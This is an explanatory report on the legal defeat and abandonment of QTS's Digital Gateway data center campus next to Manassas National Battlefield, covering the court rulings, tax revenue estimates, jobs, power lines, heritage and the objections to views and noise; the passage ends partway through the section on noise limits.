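# QTS's Abandonment of the Digital Gateway Data Center Campus in Virginia

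## What was planned and how it ended

The Digital Gateway was a proposed campus of up to 37 data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, about 30 miles from Washington, D.C. QTS and Compass Datacenters wanted to build it on mostly rural land along Pageland Lane, on the western edge of Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two major battles of the American Civil War. The Prince William Board of County Supervisors, the county's elected governing body, approved the campus in December 2023. Neighbors and preservationists sued, and two courts declared the approvals void because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. On 2 July 2026 QTS, the last party still defending the approvals, withdrew its appeal to the Supreme Court of Virginia and gave up the project.

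The notice of withdrawal came from GW Acquisition Co. and GW Acquisition Co. I, the two affiliates through which QTS had applied for permission to build, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). In much of it, QTS defended the plan. In the passage published in InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*, QTS's lawyers wrote that the company had decided to terminate the project "after careful consideration". They added that the Board had approved it after years of planning and public review, and that it would have brought the county "tens of billions of dollars in capital investment", yearly tax revenue and thousands of long-term jobs. QTS promised a "responsible and orderly termination of project activities", according to Converge Digest's *QTS Drops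 Digital Gateway Data Center Campus in VA* (2026). It also stressed that it was staying in Virginia. Bafna (2026), in *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia*, reported for Reuters that the company pointed to $5 billion of investment in Central Virginia alone. In these published passages, QTS doesn't give a reason for the decision or concede that the courts were right.

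QTS could end the two-company project on its own because the courts had already ruled against the campus. On 31 March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals held that all the ordinances permitting it were void ab initio, which means that the law treats them as never having been adopted. The court suspended most of its judgment while an appeal remained possible, but the companies still could not clear land or build. The Board and Compass dropped out in April, leaving only QTS to ask the state Supreme Court to take the case. When QTS withdrew, the ruling stood and the land kept its old agricultural zoning. Building data centers there would require new ordinances, and therefore a new hearing and vote.

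### The companies and their business

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power supply, cooling, fiber-optic connections and backup generators that keep them running. A campus puts many of these buildings on one site, where they can share power lines and network links. The biggest customers are the large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. AI has increased their computing needs because training a model can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and every answer the model produces after its release takes more computing. The chips also use a lot of electricity, so developers look for large sites near high-capacity transmission lines.

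Bafna attributes Virginia's building boom to both AI and cloud computing, and the Digital Gateway's history supports including cloud computing. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) reports that landowners hoping to sell began approaching members of the Board in late 2020. That was about two years before ChatGPT's release, and AI later enlarged the market for a campus that people in the county were already promoting.

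QTS, founded in 2003 and headquartered in Overland Park, Kansas, develops and runs data center campuses in the United States and Europe for cloud platforms, AI computing, other businesses and government agencies. Blackstone, a global investment firm, bought it in 2021 for about $10 billion including debt, according to Converge Digest. The Next Web's *Blackstone’s QTS terminates its Digital Gateway data centre project in Virginia* (2026) mentions Blackstone's planned real estate trust for data centers and its stake in a cloud venture built around Google's custom chips, and concludes that the firm did not retreat from the sector despite losing this project.

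Compass Datacenters is a Texas developer backed by Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. It appears in the court records as H&H Capital Acquisitions, the applicant for its part of the site. QTS and Compass promoted the campus together, but each had its own tract and application, and either could leave without the other's consent.

The campus was planned for a region that already had many data centers. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, cited by All Virginia News, counts more than 150 operating hyperscale facilities in and around Data Center Alley, most of them in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties. Loudoun is the older center of the industry. Wittenberg (2026), in *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital*, describes Prince William as the Virginia county where the market is growing fastest.

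### How large the project was

QTS gave up less than half of the Digital Gateway's 2,100 acres, though headlines such as w.media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026) give the impression that all of that land was its own.

The 2,100 acres are the planning area. *PW Digital Gateway*, the Prince William County planning office's page on the project, lists it as 194 parcels and 2,139 acres between Route 29 and Route 234 (Sudley Road). The first application covered only 27 parcels in four places along Pageland Lane. In July 2021 the Board told its planners to study the whole corridor, partly to consider traffic and the environment together and to examine the land next to the battlefield park and a state forest. The planners stressed that the resulting boundary defined only what they would review.

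The area on which the Board later allowed data centers was smaller. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*, the Court of Appeals' opinion of 31 March, set out the size of each of the three approvals as the Board finally passed them:

| Approval | Company | Acres | Floor area allowed | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass Datacenters | 884 | 11.5 million sq ft | 85 feet on most of the land |
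| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 | 7 million sq ft | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 | 3.7 million sq ft | 60 feet |
| Total | | 1,760 | 22.2 million sq ft | |

QTS's two tracts, on either side of Compass's, covered 876 acres, half of the approved land. They accounted for 10.7 million square feet of floor area, slightly less than half of the approved total. The planning area contained nearly 380 more acres, which Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world’s largest data center campus* describes as roads, environmental buffers and parcels of homeowners who had agreed to sell.

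The companies assembled the site through sale agreements with nearly 100 residents, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026), and some of those residents still lived on the land and paid tax on it during the lawsuits. QTS therefore abandoned largely contracts and a claim to permission to build, rather than land it owned.

Published floor areas also vary slightly. Quartz (2026) gave 11.55 million square feet for Compass, which matches the court's figure, but about 11.3 million for QTS, some 600,000 more than the two QTS approvals allowed. The court's figures are safer because they describe what the Board passed.

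The planned 22.2 million square feet across 37 buildings averages 600,000 square feet per building. Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026) puts a single building at about 150,000 square feet, roughly one football field wide and three long. The figures are consistent if 150,000 square feet is the ground a building covers and a typical building has four floors, which the height limits would have permitted on most of the site. Quartz counted the campus among the earliest gigawatt-scale proposals, a gigawatt being the unit for the output of large power stations, and both promoters and reporters described it as the largest in the world.

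### Two levels of permission

The Board had to act twice before anyone could build on this scale, and part of the county's decision survived the lawsuits because the two actions were different.

The first was a change to the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range statement of how it expects to use its land. The plan had designated the Pageland Lane corridor for agriculture, large rural lots and environmental protection, and an amendment in November 2022 redesignated it for technology. The planning office describes such amendments as "guidance for future development". Landowners and later Boards can see from them what the county intends, and developers cite them when seeking further approvals. The amendment did not itself give landowners the right to build data centers.

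That right comes from a rezoning, an ordinance that changes what an owner may legally build on particular parcels. The Board passed three for the Digital Gateway in December 2023, one for each row of the table above. Although the Board handled them at the same meeting, they were legally separate, as Raphael insisted, so a neighbor with the right to challenge one did not automatically have the right to challenge the other two.

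The Pageland Lane site was also outside Prince William County's Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District. The county had already created this district to attract data centers to places with suitable infrastructure while limiting the effect on nearby communities.

Proffers are promises that a developer makes to win a rezoning. Once the Board accepts them, they become part of the ordinance and bind the developer for as long as the ordinance remains in effect. Residents therefore need to be able to read the proffers as well to know what a rezoning would allow. For the Digital Gateway, the companies promised, among other things, to limit noise from the buildings to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, measured at the edge of any residential land. The limits did not cover construction or emergency generators.

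Most of the homeowners who defeated the rezonings had earlier sued over the plan amendment too. The Court of Appeals rejected that challenge in 2025, and the state Supreme Court declined to hear it that December. The 2025 and 2026 rulings against the rezonings therefore removed the permission to build but left in place the plan amendment, which states the county's intention for the land.

### Chronology

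- **20 July 2021.** The Board began the process of amending the comprehensive plan and widened the study area to the whole corridor.
- **1 November 2022.** The Board adopted the amendment by five votes to two.
- **12–13 December 2023.** After a meeting of 27 hours the Board passed the three rezonings, four to three with one abstention. Both its own staff and the county's Planning Commission had recommended that it refuse them.
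- **January 2024.** Opponents filed two lawsuits. One came from the Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners (the Oak Valley plaintiffs). The other came from a group of landowners with the backing of the American Battlefield Trust, a nonprofit that preserves battlefields; they are known as the Burke plaintiffs, after Katy Burke, the first name on the case.
- **31 October 2024.** Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the Burke plaintiffs' suit without a trial.
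- **7 August 2025.** Judge Kimberly Irving, who had held a five-day trial in the Oak Valley case in June, ruled that all three rezonings were void. The law firm Bean Kinney gives the exact date.
- **31 March 2026.** The Court of Appeals unanimously upheld Irving's judgment and reversed Hudson's ruling on the same advertising defects. Some accounts, Broadband Breakfast's among them, put this decision in February, but the opinion bears the March date.
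- **14 April 2026.** The Board, after spending $1.72 million on the litigation, voted unanimously to stop defending the rezonings, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
- **Late April 2026.** Compass decided not to appeal.
- **2 July 2026.** QTS withdrew.

### A newspaper notice as the cause

Many reports attribute the outcome to a single cause. Tom's Hardware put "a newspaper-notice technicality" in its headline, and Broadband Breakfast wrote that the residents won "on a technicality". This is partly right about the legal ground, because the courts voided the rezonings over defective advertising and Raphael expressly declined to take sides on whether data centers are good for the county. But it is disputed whether this explains why the campus will not be built.

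The American Battlefield Trust disputes that the defect was trivial. It says that a lame-duck Board rushed through an illegal vote before the terms of two members who favored data centers ended, and that the public could not read the proposal's text when it should have been able to. The Trust was a party to the fight, and its account is partisan. But Broadband Breakfast's word "technicality" fits poorly with its own report, which quotes a November 2023 memo from the county attorney, Michelle Robl. She warned the Board that opponents would probably have grounds to challenge the vote, and the Board went ahead anyway.

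Nobody repaired the mistake, although a county that has advertised a hearing badly can ordinarily advertise, hold the hearing and vote again, and the Court of Appeals' ruling did not forbid that. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told Northern Virginia Magazine that by the time of the ruling voters had removed the project's supporters from the Board, and that a new Board would have refused it. Public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project itself", in words quoted by All Virginia News. Merritt's organization had filed a brief on the homeowners' side, so this is an opponent's reading. Raphael, who had no such stake, made the narrower point that it was unclear whether the rezonings would have passed even in 2023 if the Board had postponed the vote to advertise properly. They had passed by one vote, and the chair who cast it, Ann Wheeler, left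 office at the end of that year.

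## The case for the campus: tax revenue, existing power lines and landowners who wanted to sell

The plan for a data center corridor began with homeowners on Pageland Lane who wanted to sell. They combined more than 200 properties into one proposed business park, according to Data Center Frontier's *PW Digital Gateway Advances as Prince William Supervisors Back Massive Project*, and QTS and Compass then applied to build on much of it. The Board's majority under Ann Wheeler wanted revenue, and it joined the owners and companies in defending the campus mainly as a way to fund schools and services without asking homeowners to pay more. They also argued that Pageland Lane was a suitable site because large power lines already ran along the road.

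### Why the county wanted data centers

Residential tax bills supplied more than 80 percent of Prince William County's general fund revenue, according to the supporters' brochure, LSI Communications' *Benefits Analysis of PW Digital Gateway* (2022). The county wanted to raise the commercial share of its tax base to 35 percent. In *PW Digital Gateway will lower tax burden on homeowners, fund schools*, Gainesville resident Kott (2022) argued that the county could reach that goal only if it changed its approach to where businesses could build. Data centers, unlike new houses, add no children for the county to educate, and Kott expected them to need little from the police or the roads.

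On 20 July 2021, the day it began the plan amendment, the Board also adopted a strategic plan with the goal of expanding commercial tax revenue. The county's planning staff cited that goal when they recommended the amendment (Prince William County, 2022), although they opposed the rezonings a year later. Supervisor Victor Angry, who had campaigned on commercial revenue, told the November 2022 meeting that the county had to "take this shot".

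Supporters could point to neighboring Loudoun County, which collected about $2.3 billion in data center tax revenue from 2018 to 2022, according to a George Mason University analysis cited by the Prince William Chamber of Commerce (2024). The Chamber credited that money with better-funded schools and less reliance on residential taxes.

### How a data center pays local tax

Most of the revenue comes from two taxes. The county charges real estate tax on the land and the building, usually including the generators, chillers and power equipment fixed to it. It also taxes the computers inside each year, at a much higher rate but on only part of their purchase price. Under the schedule in Prince William County's *Business Tangible Property Tax*, that part is 50 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third, 10 percent in the fourth and 5 percent from the fifth year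 on.

The rates for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 July 2026, are $0.865 per $100 of assessed value for real estate and $4.50 per $100 for computers, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. Suppose a data center has land and buildings assessed at $400 million and has just bought $400 million of computers. If the rates and the real estate assessment stay the same, it pays:

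| Year | Taxable value of computers | Computer tax | Real estate tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $9.0 million | $3.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 2 | $140 million | $6.3 million | $3.5 million | $9.8 million |
| 3 | $80 million | $3.6 million | $3.5 million | $7.1 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $1.8 million | $3.5 million | $5.3 million |
| 5 and later | $20 million | $0.9 million | $3.5 million | $4.4 million |

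Both sums in the example are realistic. The 39 fully equipped data centers in Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) had an average assessment of $397 million, and operators reported equipment that cost about $384 million per completed building.

The total falls by almost two thirds in four years unless the operator buys new machines, so the county's income depends on how often operators replace them. Operators used to do this every three or four years. Prince William County now puts the cycle at five to six years or longer, with faster turnover for AI chips. The county's finance staff welcome the longer cycle because it makes revenue steadier, but it also reduces revenue from the same stock of machines. If an operator replaces $400 million of computers every three years, the schedule yields an average of $6.3 million a year, compared with $3.75 million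 if it replaces them every six years. Frequent upgrades of AI chips would offset some of that loss.

The Board's choice of rate has mattered just as much. According to WTOP's *Prince William data center revenue hits $100M mark* (2023), the county taxed computers at $1.25 per $100 until 2019, and in 2021 the Board planned to raise the rate gradually to $2 by fiscal 2025. The rate that year was actually $3.70. Tax on the computers in the example would total $21.6 million over five years at today's rate, but $7.9 million at the $1.65 rate in force in 2022, when the Board was weighing forecasts for the Digital Gateway.

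### The $400 million estimate

Supporters most often quoted a February 2022 estimate by the county's own finance staff that the finished corridor would bring in about $400 million a year in local tax, after nearly $25 billion of capital investment over 20 years. In a letter summarized in Data Center Dynamics' *Fairfax County officials ask Prince William County to reconsider PW Digital Gateway*, Deputy Finance Director Tim LeClerc projected revenue of $9.8 million in the first year of operation, $204 million after ten years and $336.8 million in year 15. Revenue would eventually level out at $400.5 million, compared with the $700 million the applicants had claimed.

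LeClerc's calculation used the tax rates of the time and assumed that the companies would build everything. It counted revenue without subtracting what the county would spend. The $229 million a year that LSI Communications promised to schools was the same estimate multiplied by 57.23 percent, the share of general revenue that the county passes to its school system.

Revenue would have started slowly. If it had grown evenly between LeClerc's figures and reached $400.5 million in year 20, it would have averaged about $220 million a year over those two decades. Little of the money would have arrived before children who were in school in 2022 graduated.

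John Lyver, a NASA scientist who lives in Heritage Hunt, a community for older residents beside the site, objected that the county had left out the costs. Bristow Beat's *Financial Study Predicts Prince William Digital Gateway Won't Provide Positive Tax Revenue* reports his estimate that the county would spend about $2 billion on roads, parks, a fire station, utilities and borrowing, and that revenue would not exceed costs until 2051, when the surplus would be $45.2 million. In emails attached to the study, LeClerc called a more precise estimate an "exercise in futility" because the county had too little information.

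Lyver was right that $400 million was a gross figure, but the $2 billion looks too high. Lyver counted $530 million of water and sewer upgrades, but the county's water utility told planners that "growth pays for growth", meaning developers, rather than existing customers, would pay for the pipes their projects needed.

Later tax increases also strengthen the supporters' case. The Board approved 22.2 million square feet at Pageland Lane. If that space had matched the county's existing data centers in value and equipment per square foot in 2025, the fiscal 2027 tax rates would yield about $780 million a year. This is a rough upper estimate, since it assumes a finished, fully equipped campus and ignores any effect of so much new space on property values. Still, it suggests LeClerc's $400 million was low for a completed project, mainly because LeClerc could not have known how far the Board would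 raise the computer tax. By the December 2023 vote, QTS was already projecting $500 million a year, in a statement quoted in PW Perspective's *Prince William County Supervisors approve Digital Gateway*.

### From $5 billion to $100 billion of investment

Estimates of the total investment varied even more. Wheeler gave a range of $5 billion to $20 billion, county staff said nearly $25 billion, QTS wrote of "tens of billions" when it withdrew, and some press reports put the campus at $100 billion. These figures describe what companies would have spent, not what the county would have received, and they probably cover different periods and kinds of spending.

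The staff figure is the most clearly defined. According to Kott, it covers capital investment over a 20-year build-out, with more than $4 billion in the first five years. The low end of Wheeler's range is therefore close to what the staff expected from an early phase. QTS's phrase also refers to capital investment but is too vague to verify.

The larger gap probably comes from the computers, which customers often buy and which need replacing. In the 2023 tax year, the county's fully equipped data centers were assessed at about $990 per square foot. At that value, the approved campus's land and buildings would come to $22 billion, not far below the staff's total. By 2025 the assessment had risen to about $1,580 per square foot, or $35 billion for the campus. One full set of equipment at the average purchase price would have added $39 billion, for a total of about $74 billion. Replacing the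 equipment once would take the total past $100 billion, so the highest figure is plausible only if it includes customers' machines, and probably more than one set of them.

### How revenue grew without the campus

While planning and litigation delayed the Digital Gateway, data centers elsewhere in Prince William County produced the kind of revenue the project's supporters had promised. The table combines the county's figures with the forecast in Potomac Local's *Prince William bills to rise $203 under flat tax rate* (2026). The county counts each tax year's revenue in the following fiscal year.

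| Fiscal year | Data center tax revenue | Computer tax rate per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $53.2 million | $1.25 |
| 2021 | $65.4 million | $1.35 |
| 2022 | $85.9 million | $1.50 |
| 2023 | $110.8 million | $1.65 |
| 2024 | $166.4 million | $2.15 |
| 2025 | $293.7 million | $3.70 |
| 2026 | $465.9 million | $4.15 |
| 2027 (forecast of February 2026) | $549.7 million | $4.15, later raised to $4.50 |

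The figure of about $65 million sometimes given for fiscal 2020 matches tax year 2020, so it seems to come from confusing the two calendars. The forecast for 2027 covers all taxes on data centers. InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026) attributes a similar sum to the computer tax alone, which is too high, since that tax raised $218.1 million from data centers in the 2025 tax year.

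Higher tax rates explain part of the rise. Prince William County's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report 2024* (2025) attributes $51.9 million of one year's revenue to the rate increase from $2.15 to $3.70. The next increase added about $24 million. Construction contributed more to the rise. In its 2025 count, the county had 55 completed data centers, 11 more than the year before, and another 17 buildings under construction.

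Some of the revenue may have come from Pageland Lane, because the county taxes land at a higher value once it is zoned for data centers. Vacant data center land in the county's records grew from 1,426 acres in the 2023 tax year to 4,126 in 2024, and the Board had rezoned 1,760 acres for the Digital Gateway just before the 2024 count. In 2025 the county assessed all its vacant data center land and electrical substation sites at $5.4 billion. At that year's rate, the tax on them would be about $49 million, roughly a tenth of data center revenue. Without that $49 million, the county still collected more than the $400 million that the finished Digital Gateway was supposed to bring.

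This weakens the claim that the county needed this particular campus to escape its dependence on homeowners. Supporters could still answer that revenue from Pageland Lane would have been additional, but the benefit of adding it is less clear than it was in 2022. LSI Communications had promised a more diverse tax base and a more predictable budget. Data centers already provide about 28 percent of the county's general fund tax revenue, and Prince William County now warns that this concentration leaves it more exposed to the industry's investment cycles.

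Homeowners have had a little relief. The budget the county executive proposed in February 2026 would have raised the average residential tax bill by $181, and several supervisors asked why, given the data center money. The Board instead cut the real estate rate, which lowered the average bill by $56, and gave schools $123.5 million more than the year before. Supervisor Kenny Boddye had welcomed the Digital Gateway's plan amendment in 2022 and abstained on the rezonings in 2023. On the Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* page, he describes the increase to $4.50 as "shifting more of the tax burden off of residents and onto data centers".

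### Power lines and the owners' reasons for selling

The owners' argument about the site began with the power lines they could see from their houses. A 250-foot-wide power easement runs along the east side of Pageland Lane, and steel towers belonging to the utility Dominion Energy rise above the trees and are visible from parts of the battlefield. Prince William County recorded the supporters' view that the land was "no longer rural" in its July 2022 draft of the plan, and noted that most owners inside the study area backed the change. LSI Communications called the road a busy commuter route that would keep changing anyway. It wrote that if the Board refused data centers, owners would turn to breweries, event venues and other uses that the zoning already allowed.

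The case for the campus was weak on traffic. The county's transportation staff expected 27 million square feet of data centers, the most the plan amendment envisaged, to generate about 27,300 vehicle trips on a weekday. They expected about 2,000 from the 213 homes allowed under the old plan, which permitted one for every ten acres. LSI Communications said that data centers would bring very little traffic compared with houses, but the comparison favors data centers only against much denser housing, which would have needed its own rezoning.

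The owners also had a financial reason to sell. Prince William County lists sales of data center land at between $2.3 million and $3.8 million an acre for the 2025 tax year. At those prices, a ten-acre lot, on which the old plan allowed one house, would sell for at least $23 million. The Pageland Lane owners had their own contracts, but these prices show how much a change of zoning could be worth. After the planners had set the boundaries of the study area, they received 22 requests to add nearby properties, 21 of them on Catharpin Valley Drive. Some of those owners may have wanted the profit, and others may not have wanted to live next to the campus. The county's list doesn't distinguish between the two.

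The existing lines attracted the companies because they gave access to the transmission network. Dominion had just warned that it might be unable to supply new data centers in Loudoun, and Brendel (2022) reported in *Dominion Energy says more power lines needed to support Loudoun data centers* that the shortage was of lines, not electricity. The Digital Gateway's applicants included the article with their answers to the county's Planning Commission. Wheeler said there was "not any room left" in the district the county had set aside for data centers, and Data Center Frontier also wrote that few sites there were large enough for the newest campuses.

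The easement supported the claim that the landscape had already changed, but the existing lines would not have been enough for the campus. Alex Vanegas, a senior county planner, told the Board that the campus would need new substations and transmission lines. He added that Dominion expected to need more transmission in the county with or without it. Wheeler's point about space may hold for a single campus of this size, but the 11 data centers added in the 2025 count show that the industry could keep growing in the county without Pageland Lane.

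### Jobs

QTS spoke of thousands of long-term jobs, and the county's planners had reached a similar number. They assumed one employee for every 6,500 to 9,000 square feet and applied both ratios to a small build-out of 13.2 million square feet and a large one of 27 million. The results ranged from 1,471 to 4,154 jobs, and the planners used the average, 2,665, as their headline figure. The same ratios give about 2,500 to 3,400 jobs for the 22.2 million square feet that the Board finally approved, so "thousands" was a fair description of a finished campus.

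That is few jobs for the money and land involved. Potomac Local (2019) reported that 41 data center projects in Prince William had brought $9 billion of investment and just over 1,170 skilled jobs, or nearly $8 million per job. Statewide, operators reported $48.6 billion of investment and 1,610 net new jobs in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), with about two thirds of the investment exempt from sales tax. That is $30 million per job, although some of the jobs may follow the spending by a year or more.

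Construction employs more people, but for a shorter time. The Prince William Chamber of Commerce's *Data Center Development* cites a national business lobby's estimate that an average data center employs 1,688 local workers while it is being built. The companies expected to build at Pageland Lane for two decades, so some people could have worked there for much of their careers. The largest job claims use a broader measure. *Virginia Data Centers Drive $40 Billion in Statewide Economic Impact* (2026), a release from the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a trade group, says that data centers "supported" more than 112,000 jobs in the state. Such counts usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages, so they are little help in estimating how many people would work on one campus.

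Potomac Local attributed the data center industry's popularity among county leaders to its combination of few employees and large tax payments. The campus would have created few jobs, but its small workforce was part of its strength as a revenue project.

### Open space, height limits and cooling

Supporters argued that a planned campus would protect the area better than scattered development. The plan amendment set aside about 808 of its 2,139 acres as parks and open space, with three parks and a 500-foot-wide wildlife corridor. Builders were to leave at least 30 percent of their land open, instead of the usual 20 percent for this type of district, and to color walls facing the battlefield dark green or brown. LSI Communications described the trails and buffers as a benefit that the old zoning did not require owners to provide.

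It was less certain who would pay for all this. Lyver found that neither QTS nor Compass planned to buy 372.6 acres of the protected land, and warned that the county might have to buy it at data center prices. The planners wrote that no single developer was likely to promise the historical displays and landscaping meant for the whole corridor, so the county would have to find the money for those elsewhere.

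The height limits changed in the companies' favor. In their nonbinding 2022 guidance, the planners recommended a limit of 45 feet in the southern part of the corridor, nearest the battlefield park, and up to 85 feet in the north. In December 2023 the Board allowed 60 feet on QTS's southern tract.

On water, the applicants' representative said that most new data centers were moving to cooling systems that recirculate water or use none, so they would need a supply only for sinks and toilets. The 25 data centers then operating in the county used little water on an average day, about 18,000 gallons per building and 1.5 percent of the water utility's demand in total, though a single building could use 88,000 gallons on a peak day. The plan amendment "strongly encouraged" the newer systems but didn't require them, so only a proffer would have bound the companies to use them.

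## The case against the campus: the battlefield, noise and electricity

Opponents of the Digital Gateway thought Pageland Lane was the wrong place for data centers, regardless of what the companies promised. Neighbors feared years of construction followed by constant noise. The American Battlefield Trust wanted to protect ground where soldiers had fought, camped and died. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in northern Virginia, objected to the power lines and to building beside a national park and a state forest. It later filed a brief supporting the homeowners, together with the National Parks Conservation Association, the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks and other groups.

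The county's planning staff accepted data centers as a use for the land. Their narrower objection was that QTS and Compass wanted approval without committing to where the buildings and power lines would go. This affected most of the disputes over the battlefield, noise and electricity, because nobody could measure the effects of a campus whose layout was not yet fixed.

### Why the staff and the Planning Commission recommended denial

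The staff and the Planning Commission, which reviews land-use proposals and advises the Board, had supported the plan amendment in 2022. According to a draft resolution from Prince William County (2022), the Commission's support was conditional on builders adequately reducing noise and dealing with any environmental harm. Some residents thought the planners had already conceded too much. In *Remarks to the Prince William Planning Commission*, a speech from July 2022, Wright (2023) complained that the planners had never weighed the risks against the benefits and had considered only how to reduce the damage.

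In October 2023 county planning staff recommended that the county refuse all three rezonings, largely because the companies had left out too much information, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William County planning staff recommends denial of entire PW Digital Gateway* (2023). The Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00036, Compass Datacenters Prince William County Campus 1* (2023) gives the staff's reasons for the largest tract. County rules require a plan that shows every building, but Compass called its drawings illustrative and kept the right to change the number and size of the buildings. It also wanted to let the planning director raise the height limit from 85 to 100 feet on much of the tract without another public hearing. Such details are usually settled through the special use permit that data centers normally need outside the county's designated district,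 but Compass asked the Board to waive that requirement.

The staff compared the proposal with 12 parts of the comprehensive plan and found it consistent with seven, including land use, economic development and water supply. They found it inconsistent with the parts on design, cultural resources, the environment, electrical services and transportation, and gave those inconsistencies more weight. They reached the same 12 conclusions about QTS's southern tract. Their advice therefore only partly supports the people who wanted no data centers on Pageland Lane.

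Compass answered that it did not yet know all its tenants and needed freedom to adapt the buildings to them. It also argued that a site this large should not have to show every building's footprint in advance. That is reasonable for a campus that would have taken two decades to build, but the staff replied that only the Board could waive the requirement, and Compass had not asked it to. Wheeler told InsideNoVa that the companies might well be able to address the staff's concerns. She called the campus "not just a planning exercise, but a transformational project" for the county.

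The companies submitted revised applications only days before the Planning Commission's hearing on 8 November, so the staff had to defend an assessment of outdated documents. Emilie Wolfson, the planner responsible for the Compass application, had spent about three weeks on her report and said it was unreasonable to expect the staff to review so much new material in a quarter of that time. After almost 24 hours, the Commission recommended denial of each rezoning by six votes to two, according to the names listed in InsideNoVa's *Prince William Planning Commission recommends denial of PW Digital Gateway data center* (2023).

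The votes are a poor measure of what the commissioners thought of the campus. Patty Kuntz supported it but voted for denial so that the applications would reach the Board without further delay. Tom Gordy opposed it but voted against denial because he thought the applications were not ready to go to the Board with any recommendation. The staff's advice is better evidence. At the Board's December hearing, they again recommended denying all three rezonings, partly because, as Raphael noted, the companies had still not submitted specific building footprints.

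### The battlefield beyond the park

Manassas National Battlefield Park covers only part of the land connected with the battles of July 1861 and August 1862. The American Battlefield Trust's *Data Center Developer Appeals Digital Gateway Ruling* argues that important events took place outside the park, including on the Digital Gateway site, and that construction threatened soldiers' unmarked graves. The county's records partly support both arguments.

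The National Park Service's American Battlefield Protection Program defines a battle's study area as all the ground that played a part in the battle, including land that troops only crossed or occupied, and its core area as the places where they fought. Compass's tract was in the study area for the second battle, according to the Prince William County Planning Commission's file. QTS's southern tract bordered the park, and the county's land-use map marked part of it as a registered historic site. The land clearly had historical importance, but being in the study area does not by itself mean that soldiers fought there.

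The evidence for unmarked graves comes from county staff and historical commissioners, who studied the Confederate camps at Pageland. They concluded that soldiers who died there after the first battle were probably buried in deep individual graves rather than a trench, which would make them harder to find. One camp stood on or near the Compass tract from August to November 1861. Compass had commissioned a remote-sensing survey to look for burials, but the county archaeologist had not received the results when the staff published their report. The company also had not agreed to hire a Civil War historian.

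Compass had surveyed the rest of its tract more thoroughly. Its archaeologists dug test holes every 50 feet outside the floodplains, identified 19 archaeological sites, and recommended ten for closer study. They also traced the boundaries of three old cemeteries and found six possible graves outside the fence of one.

The disagreement was about when to do the closer study. The county's plan called for it while the staff were still reviewing an application, so that builders could design around anything important. Compass promised to do it after the rezoning, and to excavate and record what it could not leave in place. The Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00032, Digital Gateway North* (2023) records much the same offer from QTS for its other tract, where QTS named six sites it would examine in addition to those its own survey had recommended. But by the time the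 companies did these studies, the Board would already have approved the floor area, and they would have had less reason to move a building.

The project also threatened the site of a community along Thornton Drive where formerly enslaved families settled after the war. Census records from 1870 to 1930 show about 15 households there, and the community had its own school. The Park Service wrote that the companies had not properly assessed places like this. The county's Historical Commission cited the community when it recommended denial in September 2023. Compass offered to give the county the settlement and school site as a park, with $175,000 for memorials.

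### Views from the park

To find out whether park visitors would see its buildings, Compass raised balloons to the height of possible roof corners, flew drones and took photographs from 14 points in the park, which it chose with the Park Service and the county archaeologist. The images showed buildings from only one point, about 4,000 feet away, where they appeared below the treetops and were more visible in winter. Compass assumed the buildings would be 90 feet high, although it had accepted a limit of 60 feet on that part of its land. Compass also tested three points in Heritage Hunt, where 60-foot buildings were barely visible, and only in winter.

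The staff accepted these findings but could not be sure they would apply to the finished campus. Compass had not promised to put its buildings where the images showed them. The images also left out the substations, which could be 75 feet high.

The Park Service objected to QTS's study of the company's southern tract, which bordered the park. In comments summarized by Prince William County, it called the analysis flawed and predicted significant damage to views from several points in the battlefield. It said that the muted colors in the images made the buildings look better hidden than they would be, and that a substation would stand in full view. QTS planned to screen the site with trees but had promised to maintain and replace them for only three years. The Park Service asked for a 45-foot height limit.

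Prince William County's 2022 draft plan had recommended the same limit but allowed taller buildings if a study showed that they would not affect views from the park, or that the builder had mitigated the effect. The 60-foot height the Board approved therefore depended on a study that the Park Service rejected. Compass's better results do not help QTS much, because QTS's southern tract was closer to the park and the evidence that buildings there would have intruded on the battlefield is stronger.

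The Park Service also worried about traffic. Pageland Lane carried about 5,800 vehicles a day in 2021, and the companies' consultants expected 20 million square feet of data centers to generate 19,800 trips each weekday. The companies promised to widen the road and build roundabouts. They proposed no changes to the junction of Lee Highway with Groveton Road and Featherbed Lane, because the Park Service was concerned that changes there would take park land.

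### What the noise limits allowed

The proffered noise limits of 60 decibels by day and 55 at night are easy to misread because the decibel scale is logarithmic. A 10-decibel increase means ten times as much sound power reaches the listener, and most people hear it as roughly twice as loud.

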